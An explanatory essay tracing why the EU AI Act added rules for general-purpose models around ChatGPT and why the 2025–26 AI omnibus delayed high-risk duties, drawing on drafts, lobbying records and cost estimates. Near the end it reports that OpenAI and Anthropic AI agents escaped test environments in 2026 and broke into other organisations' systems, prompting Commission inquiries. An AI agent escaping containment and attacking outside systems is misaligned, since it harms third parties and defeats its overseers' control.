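# Why the EU AI Act changed after ChatGPT and again in the 2025 competitiveness turn

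## The AI Act, its two changes and the possible causes

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It imposes duties on companies that develop AI systems and on organisations that use them in their work, including companies outside Europe if someone uses the system or its output in the EU. Apart from bans, its strictest rules are for high-risk systems, those used for purposes such as hiring, credit or medical care, where a failure could seriously harm people's safety or rights.

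The Act has changed course twice. Between 2021 and 2023, while it was still a draft, legislators added rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which had not yet begun to apply. That amendment, known as the AI omnibus, has been law since 27 July 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) considers its most consequential part to be the postponement, which moved the starting date for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The two changes do not necessarily have the same cause, since one added duties and the other delayed them.

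### Duties that depend on use

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, published on 21 April 2021, sorted AI systems much more by their use than by their technique. The legal test was a system's "intended purpose", as set by its provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market. A program that ranks documents would face strict rules if its provider sold it for ranking job applicants, and none if its provider sold it for filtering spam. The Commission took this approach from EU product-safety law, which already covered machinery, toys and medical devices.

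The top tier was a short list of bans. For example, public authorities could not use AI to score people's trustworthiness from their social behaviour and then treat low scorers badly in an unrelated part of life.

A system could fall into the next tier, high-risk, in two ways. The first was to be a safety component of a product that already needed an outside inspection before sale. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, mentions AI in robot-assisted surgery. The second was to have a purpose listed in an annex to the law. The list covered eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. The usual example is software that sorts CVs for recruiters, and the European Commission's current public guide to the law, *AI Act*, still uses it.

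Before selling such a CV-sorter, a provider would have to set up a process for finding and reducing risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation and build in automatic logs. It would also have to give employers instructions and design the system so that a person could oversee it. The system would then need a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the requirements, and an entry in a public EU database. Providers would carry out the assessment themselves for nearly everything on the annex's list, but remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, would need an outside assessor. After the sale, the provider would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

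Some of these requirements are hard to pin down. Training data, for instance, had to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and no large dataset meets that description. The proposal relied on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from European standards bodies, to turn such phrases into something an engineer can test. The law presumes that a company following these standards meets the matching requirements. A company can comply without them, but must then work out for itself what compliance means. This detail seemed minor in 2021 but became important later because the standards came late.

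The duties below the high-risk tier were light. Chatbot users had to be told they were dealing with a machine, unless that was obvious. The proposal offered only voluntary codes of conduct for all other systems, such as spam filters and video games. The European Parliament's summary describes these systems as the vast majority of AI systems.

The Commission had considered schemes ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system regardless of risk. It argued that the tiered scheme would protect people while minimising compliance costs. Its quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, first gave the impact assessment a negative opinion, then approved a heavily revised version in March 2021, a month before the Commission published the proposal.

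The European Commission called the draft "future-proof", and it did allow the Commission to add high-risk uses without passing a new law. These uses had to fall within the eight existing areas and be at least as dangerous as those already listed. This power was adequate for a new kind of exam-marking software, but not for a model that can mark exams, write code and give medical advice, because such a model has no single intended purpose to classify. Imposing duties on the model itself, whatever people later did with it, meant changing the law's basic design rather than just the annex, which required the agreement of Parliament and the Council.

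### How a proposal becomes EU law

Most EU laws, including the AI Act and its amendment, go through the ordinary legislative procedure. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose a law. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where the governments of the member states vote, then decide on the proposal on equal terms.

The Council and Parliament each work out their own position first. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes how national experts go through the technical points while the member states' ambassadors handle the more political ones. The governments can then adopt a "general approach", a political agreement that shows Parliament where they stand. In Parliament, one member, the rapporteur, leads a committee's work on amending the proposal, and "shadow rapporteurs" from the other political groups (alliances of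 like-minded parties) follow that work. The committee's version becomes the negotiating mandate unless enough members ask for a vote of the full Parliament and win it.

Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then meet in a trilogue, with the Commission present. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 973 such meetings between 2019 and 2024. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues. Staff settle many technical points in separate meetings, and a four-column working document shows each institution's position and the compromise. Once the negotiators have a deal, Parliament and the Council each vote on the same text. For the AI omnibus, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026).

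This procedure affects how much anyone can learn about causes. The opening positions are public and dated, so a reader can see when an idea entered the text and which institution put it there. The bargaining is much harder to follow. Del Monte cites an EU court ruling that criticised the "absence of detailed and uniform minutes" of trilogue work. The final votes are public, but they are on the whole package. Members of Parliament can still propose changes then, but any change they adopt sends the text back for renegotiation. A member who wants the law but dislikes three of its articles will therefore probably vote yes, and the voting record will not show those objections.

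### Dates

- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT
- 6 December 2022: the Council adopts its position
- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopts its position
- 9 December 2023: the trilogue reaches agreement
- 13 March and 21 May 2024: Parliament and the Council approve the Act
- 6–9 June 2024: European election
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force
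- 19 November 2025: the Commission proposes the AI omnibus
- 27 July 2026: the AI omnibus enters into force

### Four possible causes and what each predicts

If a new technology or an incident involving it drove a change, the change should come afterwards and address what the technology or incident revealed. Timing alone proves little, because there is AI news every week and some event will precede any amendment. The content of the rule is better evidence, especially when an earlier draft lacks it. For example, ChatGPT came out six days before the Council adopted its position. Governments do not draft a position on a law of this size in six days, so anything in the Council's text on general-purpose AI must have originated earlier. A provision that first appears in Parliament's text of June 2023 could be a response to ChatGPT.

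The AI omnibus contains a clearer case of a rule that directly addresses an earlier development. Besides postponing duties, it bans AI systems, often called "nudification" apps, that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) refers to the "widespread use" of such systems since the Act's adoption.

New evidence about how the law would work is a different kind of cause, because it can prompt a change even when nothing in the outside world has changed. It might show that a duty costs more than expected, or that companies cannot yet fulfil it. If such evidence drove a change, it should predate the change, and the change should address the problem it revealed. Late standards, for example, are a reason to delay a duty until the standards are ready, but a poor reason to drop it. If an amendment responds to late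 standards with a delay and also loosens rules unrelated to standards, the evidence explains the delay, but the loosening must have another cause.

The preamble to the omnibus gives late standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies as reasons for acting. This is some evidence of the causes, because other people can check whether the standards were late. But legislators write a preamble to justify a law they have decided to pass, and they have no incentive to include reasons that would embarrass them.

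Partisan turnover means a change in which parties hold power or seats, here through the European election of June 2024. If it caused a change in the Act, that change should have started after the election, and the parties that gained seats should have pushed it through. Negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, and both institutions had approved the Act before the election. The approaching election may have hurried the negotiators, but its result cannot have caused the rules.

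The omnibus came after the election, as the turnover explanation predicts, but so did everything else in 2025. The second half of the prediction, about which parties supported the amendment, therefore matters more. If parties that lost seats supported it about as strongly as parties that gained them, the old Parliament might well have passed it too. A simple turnover explanation also has to account for some continuity, since Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission both when it proposed the Act and when it proposed to delay it. The governments in the Council change through national elections, which follow their own calendars.

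The remaining possible cause is pressure from outside the legislature or from the economy, in the form of requests from companies, national governments inside the EU, or foreign governments such as the United States. If pressure drove a change, the change should match what these actors asked for, regardless of who held the seats in Parliament. But a match alone does not show that pressure was the cause, as the 2021 proposal illustrates. In the public consultation before it, more than half of the respondents with a view on enforcement wanted companies to assess their own high-risk systems, with checks by the authorities afterwards. Business associations especially favoured this approach, and the proposal adopted roughly that for most of the systems listed in its annex. The Commission may have been responding to business, but it also had its own reason, which was that expertise in auditing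 AI was only beginning to develop. It might have made the same choice without hearing from any business association.

Requests that failed are as informative as requests that succeeded. If companies asked for ten things and got two, their pressure looks weaker than it would if we counted only the two. It also helps to know whether legislators already wanted a change before anyone asked for it. The word "competitiveness", the usual label for the 2025 turn, is weak evidence by itself because the concern was there from the start. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president who presented the original proposal, promised in the European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021) that its rules would "ensure that the EU remains competitive along the way". An explanation of the 2025 turn needs to show why a concern that had been used to justify the law came to justify a delay.

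These causes probably combined. A report on Europe's economy, like the one Mario Draghi wrote for the Commission in 2024, can persuade some readers and give others support for a position they already hold. Late standards may have given companies an argument for a delay they would have wanted anyway, and a new Parliament may have been more receptive to it. The omnibus may also have several causes because different parts of one amendment can have different origins. According to Lewis Silkin, the postponement was the Commission's idea, whereas the nudification ban was missing from the Commission's omnibus proposal and came in at Parliament's initiative during the trilogue.

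Two changes to one law also cannot establish a general rule about how the EU regulates technology. The changes are not independent, since the same institutions made both and the later one amended text that the earlier one had helped to produce. Adding a chapter to a draft is also a different political act from delaying a law that companies are already preparing for, so if a cause mattered in only one case, that may only reflect this difference. The dates and documents can still rule out a cause for a particular change, as they rule out the election as a cause of the general-purpose model rules, or tie a particular clause to a particular event.

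## What successive drafts show about the rules for general-purpose models

Governments in the Council had been discussing since 2021 who should answer for general-purpose models, and the Council's draft of the Act had already changed direction once before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The usual account, which traces the Act's rules for these models to ChatGPT, is therefore at best half right. The same applies to the claim by CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that the emergence of such models during the legislative process led lawmakers to add a separate regime for them.

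### The Council's drafts, 2021 to 2022

Under the Commission's original proposal, a company that trained a general model had almost no duties. If one company trained a language model and a second built a CV-sorter on it, the second would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have all the duties, including examining the training data for bias. The first company appeared only in the preamble, as one of many suppliers who "should cooperate, as appropriate". *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the drafts, explains that the Commission was mostly thinking of models trained for a specific task, and expected the second company to get what it needed from its supplier.

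The difficulty is that the second company may never have seen the training data. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and others warned about general-purpose AI in the August 2021 public consultation.

Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating six-month presidency and so drafted its compromise texts, proposed to exempt the developers explicitly. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November, added an article under which selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself trigger any requirement of the Act. Anyone who put such a system to a high-risk use would become the provider and owe the full set of duties. The draft's preamble mentions "generative AI systems (such as text, video or images)",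 so the Slovenian drafters knew about this technology a year before ChatGPT and chose to place no requirements on its developers.

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed this. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, deleted the Slovenian article and put most of the high-risk requirements on the developer of any general-purpose system that someone might use in a high-risk way. In the CV-sorter example, the first company would now have to manage risks, check its data, write technical documentation and instructions, make the model accurate and secure, and help the second company comply. France left out the requirements for automatic logs and human oversight. The developer would assess its own compliance, and the duties would apply even if it sold only a pre-trained model for others to adapt.

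Small and medium-sized companies were exempt, as was any developer that ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

The Czech presidency, which came next, kept this structure but postponed the decision on how the requirements would apply to general-purpose systems. Under the Council's position of 6 December 2022, the Commission would decide this later through implementing acts (detailed rules that it adopts under an existing law). *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes this as a way to avoid a clash between governments whose views were diverging. The Council also kept the exemption for developers that excluded high-risk uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) called the exemption a loophole because a developer could shed its responsibility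 with a standard legal disclaimer.

France had written the basic scheme for these Council rules in May, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* notes that a Czech draft preceding the adopted version already left the details to the Commission. These drafts rule out some legal scholars' description of the rules as a quick response to ChatGPT, which came out six days before the Council adopted them.

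### Parliament's article on foundation models

Parliament was slower, so it had six months to take ChatGPT into account. Its members had debated general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, according to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. In March 2023 the two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a member of the centre-right European People's Party, objected that this would catch many activities "that are not risky at all".

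Parliament settled on something narrower, Article 28b, and adopted it with the rest of its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The article covered "foundation models", a Stanford University paper's term for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, people's rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, involve independent experts, and document any risks they could not remove. Developers of models that generate content would also have to disclose that AI had made it, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

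Unlike the Council's duties, these applied however the model was later used, so a disclaimer about high-risk uses would not have removed them. The clauses on generated content and copyright have no counterpart in the French text of 2022. They deal with problems that became prominent once millions of people were using chatbots, as one would expect of a response to a new technology. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call Parliament's text the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI.

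In Uuk's view, the gap in the Act was already known, and ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". He is not a neutral witness, since he heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, which lobbied for such rules, and he worked on them himself. The Council's drafts confirm that the gap was known, but the political effect is harder to check. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter inside the Commission, has also described this effect, saying that general-purpose AI's seemingly sudden appearance created "enormous time pressure". Both men say that ChatGPT made the issue urgent, although Mazzini considers the outcome partly a mess and Uuk considers it a successful adaptation.

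Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have mentioned general-purpose AI, perhaps in the Council's weak form. ChatGPT probably changed how much developers had to do and whether they could opt out.

### Lobbying in 2023 and the three-country paper

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered in 2023, up to mid-October, and 185 of them were with companies or trade associations. Meetings peaked in March, when the rapporteurs made their proposal. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with industry. The Observatory concludes that lobbying appears to have worked, because Parliament then dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk. But meeting counts measure access rather than influence, and Voss, whose political group was the largest in Parliament, had his own objection to the idea.

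Position papers are better evidence because they contain specific requests. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several from the Swedish government. In September 2023 Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only when someone used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft asked legislators to delete the references to independent experts, and the US government suggested in August that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the copyright summary, and Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its preferred wording.

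The companies got some of what they asked for. The final Act does not require outside experts, and it imposes duties to reduce risk only for the most capable models, though these apply whether or not the models are put to high-risk uses. But the Act kept the copyright summary, as well as a special tier for advanced models that Google had asked the negotiators to reject in October.

Two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had much smaller operations but closer ties to governments. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The company argued that the law should regulate applications of AI but not the models, and the German government adopted this argument. Mistral had 22 employees, and its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital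 affairs. In 2022, while still in office, he said "we need more regulation". A year later he helped launch an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, which warned that the Act would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models, which they called "un-tested norms". They asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with developers required to publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the three governments' resistance. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* shows that, days before the last trilogue, the three were still withholding support from Spain, which held the Council presidency.

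France's part in this is striking because the French Council presidency had been the first to put duties on these developers. A presidency drafts for all the governments, so its text need not match its own country's position. Still, Emmanuel Macron was president of France on both occasions. One change in between was that France had gained a company that hoped to compete with OpenAI.

### The December 2023 deal

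The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December after a final session of about 36 hours. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models need only adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, unless the model carries systemic risk.

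The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities and can spread through the many products built on a model. Providers of models that pose this risk must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave). They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

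The deal adopted Parliament's main idea, duties attached to the model itself, but dropped much of their content. A provider whose model falls below the systemic-risk tier does not have to look for risks to health or democracy. The three governments' paper also seems to have influenced the deal. The Act provides for a Code of Practice, and neither the Council nor Parliament had proposed such codes before the trilogue. Developers can follow the Code to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards exist, but it supplements binding duties, so the three governments did not get the self-regulation they had asked for.

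The open-source exemption shows how hard it is to assign credit. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes Macron's open lobbying for exemptions for open-source providers such as Mistral, and a broad exemption appears in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft from 6 December. But the European Parliament records that it had already agreed in June to exempt most open-source components, so the December draft does not by itself show that the lobbying worked.

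Reconstructing the negotiations step by step, a method called process tracing, reveals a little more. Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, argues that legislators held out against the large American firms until June 2023 and gave way once smaller European firms had won over their own governments. This is an undergraduate thesis from Peking University, so it deserves limited weight, but Corporate Europe Observatory also came to think that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had made the difference. European and American lobbying are hard to separate, though. In February 2024 Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership that included a €15 million investment, and the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that American firms had lobbied less towards the end of the talks because Mistral was doing the work for them.

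Palmiotto (2024), in *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, traced the protection of fundamental rights across the whole law and found the trilogue decisive. Parliament strengthened the safeguards there, while the Council had the most influence on policing, migration and national security. The softer rules for models were therefore not part of a general defeat for Parliament, though they may have been part of a bargain. The drafts show that the rules were softened in the second half of 2023 and exactly what was removed. They don't show whether there was a bargain, or whether the French government acted because Mistral asked it to or because it wanted a French AI industry anyway.

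The public argument was about competitiveness. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, said that Europe's future competitiveness depended crucially on developing AI in Europe. This argument helped weaken the text six months before the June 2024 election, which makes it harder to treat the election as the origin of the competitiveness turn.

### The compute threshold

The negotiators used computing power to identify models that carry systemic risk. A model is presumed to belong in this upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

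A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

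6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴

This is just below the threshold. If the same model were trained on 17 trillion tokens, it would reach 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations and the presumption would apply, although the two versions might be hard to tell apart in use.

According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the negotiators discussed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶. The example model uses 9,000 times as much compute as the lowest threshold and less than a tenth of the highest, so the choice of threshold largely determined who would carry the heavier duties. In early 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory counted only one system above the chosen threshold, GPT-4.

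Compute is also only a rough stand-in for capability. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 150 trillion tokens would reach the same 9 × 10²⁴, and a smaller model trained on more or better data can outperform a larger one. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold and place a model in the upper tier on other grounds, such as test results or number of users. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

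### From the deal to enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Code of Practice, which nearly a thousand participants worked on, came out three weeks earlier despite objections from the US government. Uuk lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among more than twenty signatories. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

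The Commission could not enforce any of these rules during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI omnibus did not postpone these duties. Its negotiators did discuss related questions, including the AI Office's power over systems that a company builds on its own model and a six-month grace period for adding machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, according to an April note from the Council of the EU (2026). So the 2025 turn delayed the high-risk rules, the oldest part of the law, but not the newer duties that companies and governments had fought over in 2023. One reason is that the newer duties were already in force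 when the Commission proposed the omnibus.

The first real test of the enforcement powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026 both companies disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

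Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers such cases. The Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Slovenian draft of November 2021 already exempted research, and it also freed general-purpose systems from every duty. France deleted the exemption for general-purpose systems six months later, but the research exemption is still in the law.

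## What reports, cost estimates and lobbying records show about the 2025 turn

When the Commission proposed to delay the duties for high-risk systems, they did not yet apply to any company. Nobody could therefore measure their effect on European competitiveness, so supporters and critics of the delay argued from forecasts, surveys and missed deadlines.

### The proposal of November 2025

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the law's annex, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed tying the start to a Commission decision confirming that companies had enough support to comply, such as harmonised standards or official guidelines. The duties would start six months after that decision for the listed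 uses and twelve months after it for products. Without a decision, they would start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

For example, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027, a provider of CV-sorting software would have had to comply from 1 August 2027, about a year later than planned. If the Commission had never confirmed, the delay would have been sixteen months.

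The delay would have amounted to an exemption for some systems. The Act does not apply the high-risk duties to systems already on the market when those duties start, unless the provider later changes the design significantly. If the duties had started in December 2027, a CV-sorting system first sold that October could have stayed exempt from them as long as its design did not change significantly. The Commission also wanted to clarify that selling one unit before the duties started would exempt all later units of the same model. Only systems meant for public authorities had a final deadline for compliance, in August 2030.

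Besides changing dates, the Commission proposed to drop the "AI literacy" duty, which since February 2025 had required companies to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission and the member states would encourage training instead. The Commission also proposed to end a registration duty for providers whose system falls within a high-risk area but who conclude that it is not dangerous, for instance because it only does preparatory work. Providers would still have to write down their reasoning and show it to the authorities on request.

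Providers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The Commission wanted to extend this to all AI systems and models, under conditions. Companies that had just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business would get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. The proposal would also give the AI Office more systems to supervise, so it did not only loosen the rules.

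### The Draghi report and speech

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, published his report on Europe's economy in September 2024, three months after the European election. But the Commission had requested it well before the election. In *Opening keynote speech by President von der Leyen*, von der Leyen (2025) said she first called him about two years before the speech, so in 2023. The concern that led to the report therefore predates the new Parliament.

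Draghi's *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) called the AI Act's ambitions "commendable" but warned that the Act's complexity and its overlaps with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, could hold back European AI. The report also noted that only 11% of EU companies had adopted AI and that 73% of the foundation models developed since 2017 came from the United States. AI in the EU attracted an estimated $8 billion in venture capital in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the US.

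None of this measures the effects of the AI Act, which had been in force for less than six weeks. At most, some investors may have stayed away because they expected the law. Draghi attributed the American lead mostly to the size of US cloud companies and the availability of venture capital.

Draghi's main proposals on AI included more computing power and common rules for sandboxes (supervised schemes in which companies test new products), but no delay to the AI Act. In *Draghi on Europe*, Collison quotes a passage of the report that criticises the extra requirements for general-purpose models above a computing threshold, but the omnibus did not change that threshold. The Commission could therefore use the report to support lighter rules in general, but much less to support the particular delay it proposed.

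Draghi asked for that delay a year later. In a speech on 16 September 2025, he said that the Act's first rules had "landed without major complications" but that the high-risk stage should be "paused until we better understand the drawbacks" (Draghi 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He was thus acknowledging that the drawbacks were still unknown. A pause would give companies time to prepare, but it would not produce evidence about how the duties work in practice. The speech also cited a 20% increase in the cost of data for EU firms compared with American ones, but that figure concerns the GDPR, not the AI Act.

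By then the Commission had a much wider programme of deregulation, which it called "simplification". According to *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a paper from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, the Commission proposed ten omnibus packages in 2025, on subjects from the environment to defence. Its target was to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2030. Late AI standards can explain why the Commission turned to AI when it did and why the AI package took the form of a delay, but they cannot explain the wider programme.

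### Late standards and missing authorities

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis published with the proposal, records that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline of 31 August 2025 for the standards. Meeting it would have given companies eleven months to apply the standards before the first high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In October 2025 the two bodies announced measures to speed up the work, but their target was the end of 2026, still months after that start date.

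The Commission is partly responsible. It first requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act's requirements were final, and updated the request to match the final text only in June 2025, less than three months before the deadline. It was also still preparing its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk when it proposed the delay.

Many member states also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to tell the Commission which national authorities would enforce the Act. Without these authorities, nobody could approve the outside assessors that some systems need before sale. This was a serious problem for medical devices and remote biometric identification, but less so for the CV-sorter, whose provider can carry out the assessment itself.

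Companies had complained about these problems before the Commission acted. In one of its consultations, 77.5% of companies developing AI said their main difficulty was the timetable for the high-risk rules, because standards and guidance were missing. In a separate panel of smaller businesses, the most common problem, at 30%, was uncertainty about which rules applied to them, while 18% mentioned access to standards, guidance or similar tools. Clear guidelines would help businesses that are unsure which rules apply more than a delay would. Consumer organisations and some standards bodies opposed a delay because companies might stop investing in compliance.

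In *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus*, an analysis for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Martens (2025) accepted that a delay would allow more time for the standards. He doubted that the package would reduce uncertainty, since the Commission was promising more guidelines on top of about two dozen implementing acts and guidelines. He also expected the amendment to take at least a year to pass. It took eight months, but for most of that time companies did not know which date to prepare for. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026), negotiators reached the trilogue agreement on 7 May 2026, less than three months before the duties were due to start.

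The late standards are good evidence that some delay was needed, probably of about a year. But employers can train staff and providers can enter systems in a database without harmonised standards, so the Commission needed other reasons to change the training and registration requirements, and it mainly cited cost.

### The savings estimate

The European Commission estimated that the AI omnibus would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year, the sum of five items.

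| Change | Estimated saving per year | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the AI literacy duty | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies using AI × €1,000 |
| Delaying the high-risk duties | €68–204 million | 34% of €200–600 million |
| Moving supervision to the AI Office | €3.7 million | 62 fewer public employees |
| Simpler paperwork for slightly larger companies | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies × €2,000 |
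| Ending registration of exempted systems | €0.15 million | 1,485 companies × €100 |

The largest estimated saving comes from dropping the AI literacy duty, which is separate from the rules on high-risk systems. It accounts for half of the total at the upper end of the estimate and three quarters at the lower end. The Commission assumed an average cost of €1,000 per company, much lower than the average in its survey answers, which came disproportionately from large companies.

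For the delay, the Commission started from its 2021 estimate of what the high-risk rules would cost the whole economy, €200–600 million a year including verification. It then asked companies how much more they would pay if they had to comply without standards. In the answers, 20% expected an increase of over 80%, 13.33% expected 50–80%, and 26.67% expected 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. The average of 34% comes out if one counts the top group as 80%, takes the midpoint of the other two groups and treats everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase:

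0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 ≈ 34

Without the companies that gave no figure, the average rises to 57% and the saving to about €113–340 million. The estimate might therefore be too low, but it might equally be far too high, because the survey had only 44 respondents, all volunteers, and judging by the percentages, either 15 or 30 of them received this question. The Commission listed the saving as recurring, but it is temporary, because the extra cost of working without standards disappears once the standards exist.

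The Commission acknowledged that there were "no reliable calculations for compliance costs" because most of the Act did not yet apply. The estimate is therefore a forecast, made by multiplying an older forecast by figures from a small survey. It covers paperwork and compliance, and does not measure innovation, investment or growth.

The Jacques Delors Centre objected that the Commission had counted savings but not costs. Companies that had already prepared for August 2026 might have to pay to adapt again, and governments would have to fund the training they were now supposed to encourage. Ending the registration duty would save €148,500 a year across the EU, but it could make the Act harder to enforce, because the public register was meant to let authorities and citizens see which systems companies had exempted. The Commission's own guidance on lawmaking recommends weighing savings against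 such indirect effects.

The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, which would have required this. It argued that the changes were "technical in nature" and left no policy options worth comparing. This is hard to accept, because companies and governments were publicly asking for delays of different lengths. The Commission could have compared a fixed one-year delay with its own trigger, or delaying fines with delaying the duties themselves. Skiotytė's *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for one of Parliament's committees, also distinguished administrative simplification from changes to the substance of safeguards, and looked for both in the wider package.

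The Delors Centre exaggerated when it wrote that the European Commission had considered no negative impacts. The Commission acknowledged that a delay could postpone the benefits for people's fundamental rights. It argued that applying the rules on time might be practically impossible or extremely costly, and judged the delay proportionate. This argument is reasonable, but the Commission made it in one paragraph and did not address how many people the unregulated systems would affect.

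### Pressure from Washington

In February 2025 JD Vance, the American vice-president, told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. His European examples were the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The US and the EU reached a trade deal in July and committed in a joint statement in August to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Days later Donald Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory.

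The Commission denied that any of this determined its policy. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, told the *Financial Times* in February that its plans to cut red tape for AI did not come from American pressure. During the trade talks, its spokespeople repeatedly said that EU digital rules were not up for negotiation. In November, however, the same newspaper quoted a senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act. This does not show that the Commission gave in, but it makes it harder to treat American pressure and the changes to the Act as wholly separate.

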